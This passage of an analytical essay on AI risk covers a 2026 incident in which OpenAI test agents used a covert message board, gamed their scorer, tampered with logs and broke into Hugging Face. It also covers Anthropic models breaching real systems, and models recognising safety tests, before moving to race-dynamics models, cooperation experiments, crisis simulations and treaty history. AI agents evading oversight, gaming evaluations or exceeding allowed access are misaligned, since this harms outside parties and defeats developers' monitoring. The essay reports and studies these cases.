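| Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median of 2047, if it happens this century |

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions. The institute's milestone covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that is hard to automate would delay it, and AI could automate its own research long before then. The panel also answered before the summer's incidents and the autumn's breakthroughs in mathematics, which were a major reason for Patel's change of mind. But mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a computer can check a proof. Epoch AI's experiment suggests that progress there may not carry over quickly to research where ideas are harder to check.

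Erdil's two answers show why a distant median forecast is only partly reassuring. Someone can think full automation is most likely more than a decade away and still see a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years. Governments that prepared only for 2040 would be unprepared if the explosion came that early.

### Who noticed the failures of summer 2026

How much time people need depends on how quickly they notice a failure and respond to it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff also misjudged an alert in June.

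| Date | What people noticed | How they responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and unauthorised internet access | The managers who handled the July outage did not know what this meant |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | Security staff investigated after the agents overloaded a shared service | They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests |
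| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that intruders had entered its systems | It had already contained the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Another OpenAI alert led investigators to the agents | OpenAI began stopping the tests, informed Hugging Face and went public on 21 July |

OpenAI's full response came about eight weeks after the first sighting. The agents re-established contact within days of the July repair and entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, eight days before the alert that exposed them.

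Early accounts described a theft of test answers. OpenAI found that most of the agents already had the correct answers by then, through cheating, but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from days of work. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' conduct. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the findings that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised channel between 7 and 13 July. The agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scorer, including by tampering with logs. OpenAI chose those dates (Fortune, 2026), so the independent account does not cover the weeks of missed warnings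 or the agents' later activity in OpenAI's own systems.

The messages are also some evidence of whether AI agents restrain one another. Some agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop a transfer of private data. One hesitated because it had no authority to touch an outside company's systems, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead. As in Carlsmith's case of coordinating agents, hundreds of agents cooperated without having planned to at the start, even though their developer had intended to keep them apart. Their objective, however, was only to pass a test.

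Other developers found similar failures. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

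The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident, in which agents acted against real people during a security test. METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Carelessness at one laboratory therefore can't explain them all.

### What developers changed

OpenAI identified several causes that it could correct. During training, it had sometimes rewarded agents for the kind of cheating that later led them out of the test environment. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had also run the test without the safeguards it uses for customers. When it later added ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. It calculates that its current monitoring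 system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

The company paused reinforcement learning on its newest models, isolated its test environments more strictly and began training agents to stop when a task is impossible. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models in all training and testing that involves tools. Staff are supposed to stop the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. AISI also paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it then tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and resumed most of its work around the start of October.

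The incident followed the cycle of release, failure and repair that Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu describe. The cycle worked in the sense that everyone survived and the developers learned something. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

But OpenAI's repair in early July fixed a service failure and left the misaligned behaviour in place. Axios also reports that the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. These agents were trying to pass a test and made little effort to avoid human attention. A more capable system trying to stay hidden would have had far more use for that access.

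The delay would also matter more during an intelligence explosion. With MacAskill's three- to fivefold speed-up, an eight-week delay would span as much progress as five and a half to nine months do at today's rate. Developers could train a stronger system before they understood what had gone wrong with the last one.

### Whether better test results mean better behaviour

Later Claude models did much better in tests of the same kind of misconduct. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that, in a deliberately weakened test environment, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, did so in 3.1%. OpenAI had a less encouraging result in September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the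 model fell short in alignment tests.

The improvement at Anthropic is large, but Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to raise the possibility that it was being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in the British government's tests, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This does not show that the model was sure it was being tested or that it behaved differently as a result, but Anthropic says it makes the model's behavior in the real world harder to predict.

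Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of the situations it thinks are real and never in those it thinks are tests (the numbers here are invented). If it recognises 90% of tests, its developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of 4% (0.1 × 40%). An older model with the same tendencies that never recognised a test would score 40%. The developer would see a tenfold improvement even though both models misbehave equally often in real use.

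Nobody has shown that this explains Anthropic's results, and better training may account for most of the improvement. But the tests are becoming less able to rule out the first explanation. METR researchers compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI reports that its newer models can often recognise tests too.

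Developers can rely less on tests if they monitor systems closely in real use. OpenAI had left out this safeguard in July, and its later calculation suggests that monitoring would have worked. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May. Developers repaired specific failures within weeks once they understood them, but their methods for finding and understanding failures became less reliable.

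### What would separate the two predictions

If OpenAI's faster progress in pretraining came from a backlog of human research, loss should fall more slowly again once the backlog runs out. If AI is driving the progress, loss should keep falling at the fast rate through 2027 or fall even faster, and capability indexes should eventually rise faster too. An experiment could separate the causes more directly, for example by giving similar research teams the same computing budget but different amounts of AI help.

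The most useful comparison for judging whether failures can still be corrected is between how AI systems behave in tests and how they behave in real use. METR wants AI companies to log every incident systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. If such records showed that misconduct fell in both settings as systems became more capable, and that developers caught each new failure sooner, the case for step-by-step correction would be much stronger than it was in 2026. If misconduct fell in tests but not in real use, or if outsiders kept discovering failures before developers did, Yudkowsky and Soares's warning about misleading signs would look right.

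They would still object that a good record in real use comes from systems that had no chance of taking over. Researchers could try to offer a system a fake but convincing opportunity to take over, but METR's finding suggests that this will become harder as models get better at recognising fakes.

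## Whether rivals hold back from a danger they share

Slower change and clearer warnings help only if developers use them to hold back. A shared danger might give them a reason to do so, since a disaster that kills everyone would also destroy every company. The two race models described earlier give different results. A worse disaster makes teams more careful in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, but it deters nobody in Tan's "suicide region". In neither model can a developer change its speed over time in response to its rival.

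### When two firms would slow down by themselves

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, built a model that does. It has these rules:

- Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A year of racing adds one unit to a firm's capability.
- A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.
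- There is no risk while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm is above it, disaster can strike at a hazard rate λ, the chance per year of a disaster that has not yet happened.
- A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.
- Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it at a smaller rate, β.

Suppose that both firms start exactly at the threshold. They can pace, which here means advancing at speed *g* so that they never cross it, or they can race. If both pace, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) a year without risk. If both race, their profits grow at α − β a year until a disaster ends them. A profit of 1 a year that grows at rate *n*, with a discount rate *r* and a hazard rate λ, is worth 1/(*r* + λ − *n*) in total. The two choices are therefore worth:

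both pace: 1 / [*r* − *g*(α − β)]

both race: 1 / [*r* + λ − (α − β)]

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

Each firm weighs the yearly risk of losing everything against the extra profit growth from racing. If safety advances at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5) and joint racing raises both firms' profits by about 4% a year (α − β = 0.04), the cutoff is a 2% yearly risk. Below that, each firm does better by racing whatever its rival does, so permanent pacing is not an equilibrium.

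Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the hazard rate exceeds a higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)α. A firm that is ahead of a rival that will race no matter what can remove the risk for a while by slowing to speed *g*, because the risk depends only on the more capable firm's position. But the leader gives up growth at rate (1 − *g*)α, and its rival doesn't slow down in return. If α is 0.10 and *g* is 0.5, slowing down alone is worthwhile only when the hazard rate is above 5% a year.

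The next table uses these numbers, with a discount rate of 10%. The values are multiples of a firm's current yearly profit.

| Hazard rate above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 12.5 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 3% a year | 12.5 | 11.1 | Racing or pacing |
| 10% a year | 12.5 | 6.3 | Pacing only |

In the middle row, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this alone. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case in which the leader slows down and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then paces too, both stay safe for good. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. That small loss makes racing the better choice for a firm that expects its rival to race. As in the earlier game with two equilibria, each firm needs to be confident that the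 other will pace.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two cutoffs fall from 2% and 5% to 0.4% and 1%, because the firms then give up much less growth by pacing.

#### Why the model is less reassuring for AI

The firms in the table start at the threshold, but real developers may already have crossed it, as Pachocki's warning about scaling at maximum speed suggests. In the model, two equally capable firms above the threshold face a harder choice, because the risk continues while they wait for safety to catch up. With the numbers above and a hazard rate of 3%, they pause only if the wait is shorter than about 2.6 years, and otherwise keep racing. At a hazard rate of 10%, they will wait up to nine years.

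The cutoffs also depend on how profitable racing is, and 4% a year is low for a fast-growing industry. If joint racing raised both firms' profits by about 65% a year (α − β = 0.5), the lower cutoff would be 25% a year instead of 2%.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own profits, so they accept risks that the public would not. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, both firms race, and the chance of disaster within ten years is almost 10%. Self-interest can therefore lead firms to hold back, but not necessarily as much as the public would want. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

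### What secrecy and extra rivals change

AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them, so a rival can't see immediately that a company has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh model this delay as a lag, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it. If pacing firms progress at a fraction *g* of full speed, a firm that secretly switches to racing gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before anyone notices. With a lag of six months and *g* = 0.5, the lead equals three months of full-speed progress. The rival can then race too, but that won't close the gap.

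How much secrecy matters depends on the danger. With the same numbers as before, firms can sustain pacing at a hazard rate of 3% if the lag is under about 4.8 years. At 2.1%, just above the lower cutoff, the longest lag they can sustain it with is about five months. Above the higher cutoff, firms can sustain pacing with a lag of any length, and below the lower one they can't sustain it however open they are. Openness therefore matters most when firms think the danger only just justifies slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting outside evaluators such as METR track their internal progress, which is also the first step in Amodei's plan.

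The paper suggests that its results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but its model has only two players. In the model, a firm that slows down has only one rival to worry about, and it knows who would respond if it cheated. With more developers, the fastest one determines the risk for all of them. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of keeping to the agreed pace, the chance that all of them do is 81% with two developers and 53% with six. The model also leaves out newcomers that start after the leaders have slowed down, and governments that want AI for military power.

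Both firms in the model also know exactly where the safety threshold is and how dangerous it is to cross, but real developers disagree about both. A company that estimates the hazard rate at 1% has no reason to hold back, even if its rival estimates it at 10%.

### How people behave when they can't see the danger line

Economists and psychologists have studied shared dangers in the laboratory, usually with climate change in mind. The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the basic game in 2008. Each student in a group of six received €40 and chose in each of ten rounds to pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they lost all of it with a probability they knew in advance. Five of the ten groups that faced a 90% risk of loss reached the target, compared with one in ten at 50% and none at 10%.

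A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If the group fails, a player who paid nothing keeps an average of €4 when the chance of loss is 90%, €20 when it is 50%, and €36 when it is 10%. Paying was clearly worthwhile only in the first case, and even then half of the groups failed. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, people held back from a shared danger only when the danger was likely enough.

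Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether it matters that people know where the danger begins. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group and another €20 that they could lose but not spend. Each student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip earned €0.05 for each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought too few, every member lost about €15. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

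When the players knew that their group needed 150 chips to avoid the loss, 18 of 20 groups succeeded. The 18 included all ten groups that knew the loss would be between €10 and €20 but not its exact size. When the players knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, all 20 groups failed. These groups bought about 80 chips on average, roughly half as many as the groups that knew the threshold.

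The players' incentives explain most of this. If the threshold is known to be 150 chips and the other nine members have bought 135, a player who buys the last 15 spends €6 and saves €15, so each player gains by paying as long as the others do too. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip earns. The uncertainty makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, because a chip that costs €1 is worth €2 to the whole group but only €0.20 to its buyer.

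Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range in a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports how many groups succeeded. The middle column follows from the reasoning above.

| What players knew about the threshold | What one more €1 chip is worth to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
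|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Cooperation collapsed at about the point where a chip became worth less to its buyer than it cost.

#### Whether a warning can restore cooperation

The players in these games had to decide once, but real negotiators can learn more about a danger as they approach it. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore had 40 groups of six play ten rounds, and gave some groups a surprise warning halfway through. Each player started with $40 and lost 90% of what they had left if the group's payments fell short of the threshold. For a fair comparison, the last column shows how many groups paid at least $120, which was the true or average threshold in every version.

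| What players knew about the threshold | Average total paid | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% |

The precise warning clearly raised payments in the second half of the game, but the vague one had no reliable effect. The success rate rose from 30% to 70%, but this could be chance because there were only ten groups of each kind. Even with the precise warning, only two groups in ten paid the $132 ($22 per person) needed to be completely safe.

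### What carries over to AI

The danger threshold for AI is harder to locate than any of these. Nobody knows which system would be the first capable of taking over, and Carlsmith argues that people might pass that point without noticing. The Hugging Face break-in showed that AI agents will attack outsiders to pass a test, but not how much more capable they would have to be to threaten everyone. That made it a vague warning, and such warnings had little effect in laboratory experiments.

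The experiments also suggest caution about developers' promises. In Barrett and Dannenberg's games with a known threshold, 98% of players gave at least as much as they had pledged. With an unknown threshold, players pledged slightly more on average, but about four in five gave less than they had pledged. Many of them had used their pledges to persuade others to contribute. Developers' 2026 statements in favour of pacing may be sincere, as O'Callahan believes, but they are weak evidence of what the companies would do if slowing down became expensive.

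But cooperation collapsed in these games partly because the loss was small. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, with the threshold still between 100 and 200 chips, each extra chip in that range would be worth €1.55 to its buyer and cost €1. A player who expected the others to contribute would then want to contribute too. A developer that feared extinction would have far more at stake than a student with €15, and might hold back even without knowing where the threshold was. But it would have to believe that its restraint made a difference. If nobody else buys chips, a player can't reach even 100 alone, so everyone giving nothing remains an equilibrium however large the loss.

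AI is also harder because if one developer builds a dangerous system, the others' restraint doesn't cancel it out. In the experiments, a generous player can make up for a selfish one, because only the total counts. Even so, the two groups that knew the threshold and still failed did so because a single member of each gave much less than he or she had pledged.

Governments can also inspect, punish and negotiate for years, which the students could not. Talking helps even without such tools. A 2020 experiment, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, found that groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt about the game and expected it to go, although committed free riders ignored these messages. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest restricting trade with countries that stay out of a treaty, rather than relying on fear of an uncertain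 threshold, so that everyone knows the penalty for refusing to join in advance.

A legal limit on AI training, such as the one in MIRI's proposed treaty, would give developers a line they could all see. But going slightly over it wouldn't cause a disaster, so it would take a penalty, not just the danger, to deter a developer that was tempted to do it.

### Simulated crises

Students playing for a few euros may behave differently from ministers in a crisis, so several organisations have asked officials and experts to act out an AI emergency. One of the longest-running exercises is *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game in which teams play the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. By 2024, its facilitators had run 43 games over four years. They reported that AI races destabilised the simulated world and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding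 catastrophe.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game that 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers played in Paris. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China to slow its AI development. The players chose to race, but the moderator decided how dangerous that was, announcing that the export block had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are.

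The research organisation RAND has run a different kind of exercise, in which players spend two hours advising the US president as members of the National Security Council. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of the same scenario, in which a huge cyberattack hits the United States and the government can't tell who is responsible. About a week later in the scenario, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are spreading through computer networks around the world.

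The players wanted very different, sometimes incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Models of shared danger assume that both sides know the danger is shared. In this scenario, a threat to every country at first looked like it might be an attack by one of them, and a government that guessed wrong could have retaliated against a rival it needed as a partner. Many players also thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, it might be almost impossible to respond effectively because the agents had already spread so far. They wanted backup systems for essential services, a way to analyse hostile AI quickly, and a plan written before the crisis.

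Smith and colleagues designed the exercises on the assumption that US policy on advanced AI will probably develop through crises, because the technology's effects are too uncertain for the government to address mainly in advance. That is a reasonable forecast of how governments behave. Yudkowsky and Soares fear this pattern, because a government that waits for a crisis can learn from it only if it survives.

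Other exercises have involved more senior players but reveal less about rivalry, because they test how a government copes with misuse or an accident, not whether it would give up a lead over rivals to avoid one. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten RAND sessions in which 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts dealt with a pandemic that began with the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers responding to criminals who were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks.

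Even the games about racing are weak evidence of what real leaders would do. The players risk nothing, have a few hours to make decisions that would really take months, and know that the organisers expect something dramatic. RAND uses its sessions to find out what questions officials would ask and what they would need, rather than to predict what they would do.

Nobody can convincingly play a superintelligence in a simulation. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes Steven Adler's experience playing a misaligned AI in an AI Futures Project exercise, where each half-hour round represented a few months. He admits that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be. A game that the human side wins may therefore understate the danger.

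The result of an exercise can also depend on what its designers assume. One person played two versions of the AI Futures Project exercise. In the first, an unusually competent and worried US government led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent and worried government, while the other players behaved roughly as the participants expected them to in real life. China had much less leverage over AI development, and the AIs won easily. The designers had chosen which government would take the danger seriously, so neither result helps predict whether a real government would.

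## Whether dangerous technologies have been held back before

Governments and companies have also faced this choice in real life, with far more at stake than players in a game have. Two researchers looked for counterexamples to the claim that technology does not wait, and found many cases in which governments or companies gave up a tempting technology.

Katja Grace wrote *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) in answer to people who feared AI but had dismissed slowing it down as hopeless. She argues that restraint is ordinary, and that the world "barely pursues any technologies" out of all those it could. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). In her starkest example, the US Food and Drug Administration banned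 human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

Grace also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume, even when nobody is trying to resist it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans.

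AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas makes a similar argument in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) about technologies that promised a strategic advantage. He finds that people delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of them, even though many thought at the time that their development was inevitable.

### How the choice of cases can mislead

Grace describes her list as guesses. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases and says that many need much more analysis. Both were looking for restraint, so their lists show that it happens but not how often. Nobody has counted how many technologies people have been seriously tempted to pursue, and 160 cases of restraint would be 80% of a total of 200 but only about 3% of a total of 5,000. Somebody who looked for failed attempts at restraint could also fill a long list. For example, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery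 in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad.

The reasons people held back are often unclear. Carmakers largely abandoned electric cars in the early twentieth century. A historian could blame fashion or culture, but batteries were also too weak to compete with petrol until recently. Grace wonders whether nuclear, biological and chemical weapons belong on her list, since they may not be very useful.

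Many of the cases are also local. France banned fracking in 2011, while American companies used it to make the United States the world's largest oil producer. The ban still kept fracking out of France, which is what its French opponents wanted. But a French ban on superintelligence would not protect France from one built elsewhere. The most relevant precedents are therefore attempts to restrain everyone who could build or use a technology.

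### Five attempts at wider restraint

The table compares five such attempts. The dates in the fifth column run from the first serious alarm to when a binding rule took effect.

| Case | Incentive to go ahead | Who had to agree | Whether others could see cheating | Time from alarm to rule | How well it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan for atomic energy | Very strong for both superpowers | The United States and the Soviet Union above all | Only with intrusive inspections | Never; talks failed in 1946 | No agreement, and a Soviet bomb in 1949 |
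| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Strong for some states, weaker for allies of a superpower | Nearly every state able to build a bomb | Tests yes, secret preparations often not | 25 years (1945–1970) | Fairly well against new nuclear states, badly against larger arsenals |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Weak for most states, strong for Soviet leaders | The major military powers | Hardly at all | 50 years (from a 1925 ban on use to a 1975 ban on possession) | The Soviet Union broke it for nearly two decades |
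| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Moderate, and falling as substitutes appeared | At first, a few producing countries | Yes, from air samples | 15 years (1974–1989) | Very well |
| Human reproductive cloning | Weak | Each country separately | Attempts no, a publicised birth yes | 4 years for a European treaty (1997–2001); no worldwide one | No confirmed human clone |

#### The Baruch Plan

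The earliest of these attempts was the most ambitious. In March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima, a US government committee advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed a United Nations authority that would control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous atomic work. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that none would have a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages. Zaidi and Dafoe explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that such a plan would normally have seemed naive, but the war and the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made radical ideas respectable.

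President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him, and Baruch made it tougher. No country could veto the punishment of violators, and the process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium supplies. He said Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue with the process.

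The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order. The United States would have to destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each country would punish its own violators. In December, ten members of the United Nations' atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to rule out a secret Soviet bomb would have exposed Soviet military secrets to a rival that already had the bomb. Stalin was determined to build his own in any case. American officials were not worried enough about an arms race. Two senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but many officials expected the American monopoly to last much longer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan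 Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good enough uranium, but it tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn against concluding too much from the outcome of a single case, since one large shock might have changed it. The obstacle posed by inspections is more general. A leader confident of staying ahead has little reason to accept inspections, while a rival may fear that inspections will keep it behind.

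#### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded partly because it required much less of the strongest countries than of the others. The five states that had tested a bomb by 1967 could keep their weapons, and in return they promised to negotiate disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. All other members promised not to acquire any nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading, and many of their allies could rely on a superpower's protection instead of building nuclear weapons themselves.

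In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 2025 nine countries had them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors uncovered the programme only after the Gulf War in 1991. The treaty also did little to restrain the countries that already had nuclear weapons. The world's stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 70,000 warheads.

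For AI, this is a precedent for stopping others from catching up, which is easier than persuading the leaders to stop. Additional nuclear weapons also add little to a country's security once it has enough to retaliate after any attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau in the strategic value of AI, so the leaders in AI have less reason to be satisfied with what they have.

#### The Biological Weapons Convention

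The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it. Its military leaders had other ways to deter an attack, and they feared that germ weapons would give weaker countries a cheap means of mass killing. The convention that followed banned the development and possession of such weapons, but it had no inspectors.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged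 the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

A list of successful restraint compiled in 1985 might have included the Biological Weapons Convention, which was being secretly violated at the time. Some of today's apparent successes could also involve hidden violations. Governments have also struggled to fix the convention. Negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001, and *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* judges that countries would now struggle to agree on new obligations, such as screening orders for custom-made DNA.

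#### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed to cut production. They have since phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances.

Conditions for limiting CFCs were unusually favourable. A small number of companies made most of them, and the largest, DuPont, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986 as it looked for substitutes. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement, and rich members paid poorer ones to switch. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* describes a common way of classing such problems as "benign" if everyone wants the same outcome and increasingly "malign" as preferences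 diverge. Some researchers class ozone as benign for the European countries in that study.

Cheating could also be detected by measuring the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down. The agreement survived because people could detect the violation from abroad and had time to correct it.

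#### Human cloning

Human cloning shows that restraint doesn't always need a worldwide treaty. After British scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many countries banned human cloning. Negotiations at the United Nations produced only a non-binding declaration in 2005, yet there is no credible evidence that anyone has cloned a person.

Grace thinks human genetic manipulation is a particularly informative case, because countries have barely pursued it even though she thinks it would make them more competitive. They adopted similar rules without an explicit agreement. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

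But any competitive advantage from cloning or editing children would take decades to appear, and the first attempts would probably harm some of the children. A government that refrains therefore risks little in the near term from rivals that don't. AI, by contrast, can give a company or an army an advantage within months.

### What the wider record of treaties shows

Five famous cases could still be unrepresentative. Steven Hoffman and colleagues made the most systematic check, spending ten years collecting studies of whether treaties work and publishing their results in 2022. In an account for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman writes that they searched 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects among 24,096 records. They pooled the results of the 82 better studies.

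*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, concludes that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently succeeded. Treaties that worked did so mainly by changing what governments regarded as normal conduct, and less through slow legal processes. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to make treaties more effective, so Poirier and Hoffman recommend that governments use enforcement mechanisms more often.

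This analysis could include only treaties that somebody had already evaluated with numbers, although some accounts present it as covering all of the world's more than 250,000 treaties. Such evaluations are also hard to do well, because countries choose which treaties to join. A treaty may look effective because governments that already planned to ban a weapon signed it first, or useless because governments with a serious problem signed it to get help. If nearly every country joins, as with the Montreal Protocol, few countries are left outside the treaty for comparison.

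The result is still a reason not to rely on promises alone. A country that breaks a trade agreement can quickly lose access to markets, and the Montreal Protocol used this kind of pressure to protect the environment. An AI agreement could do the same by denying chips to countries that refused to join, though this would have less effect on countries that make their own.

### How long one AI company waited

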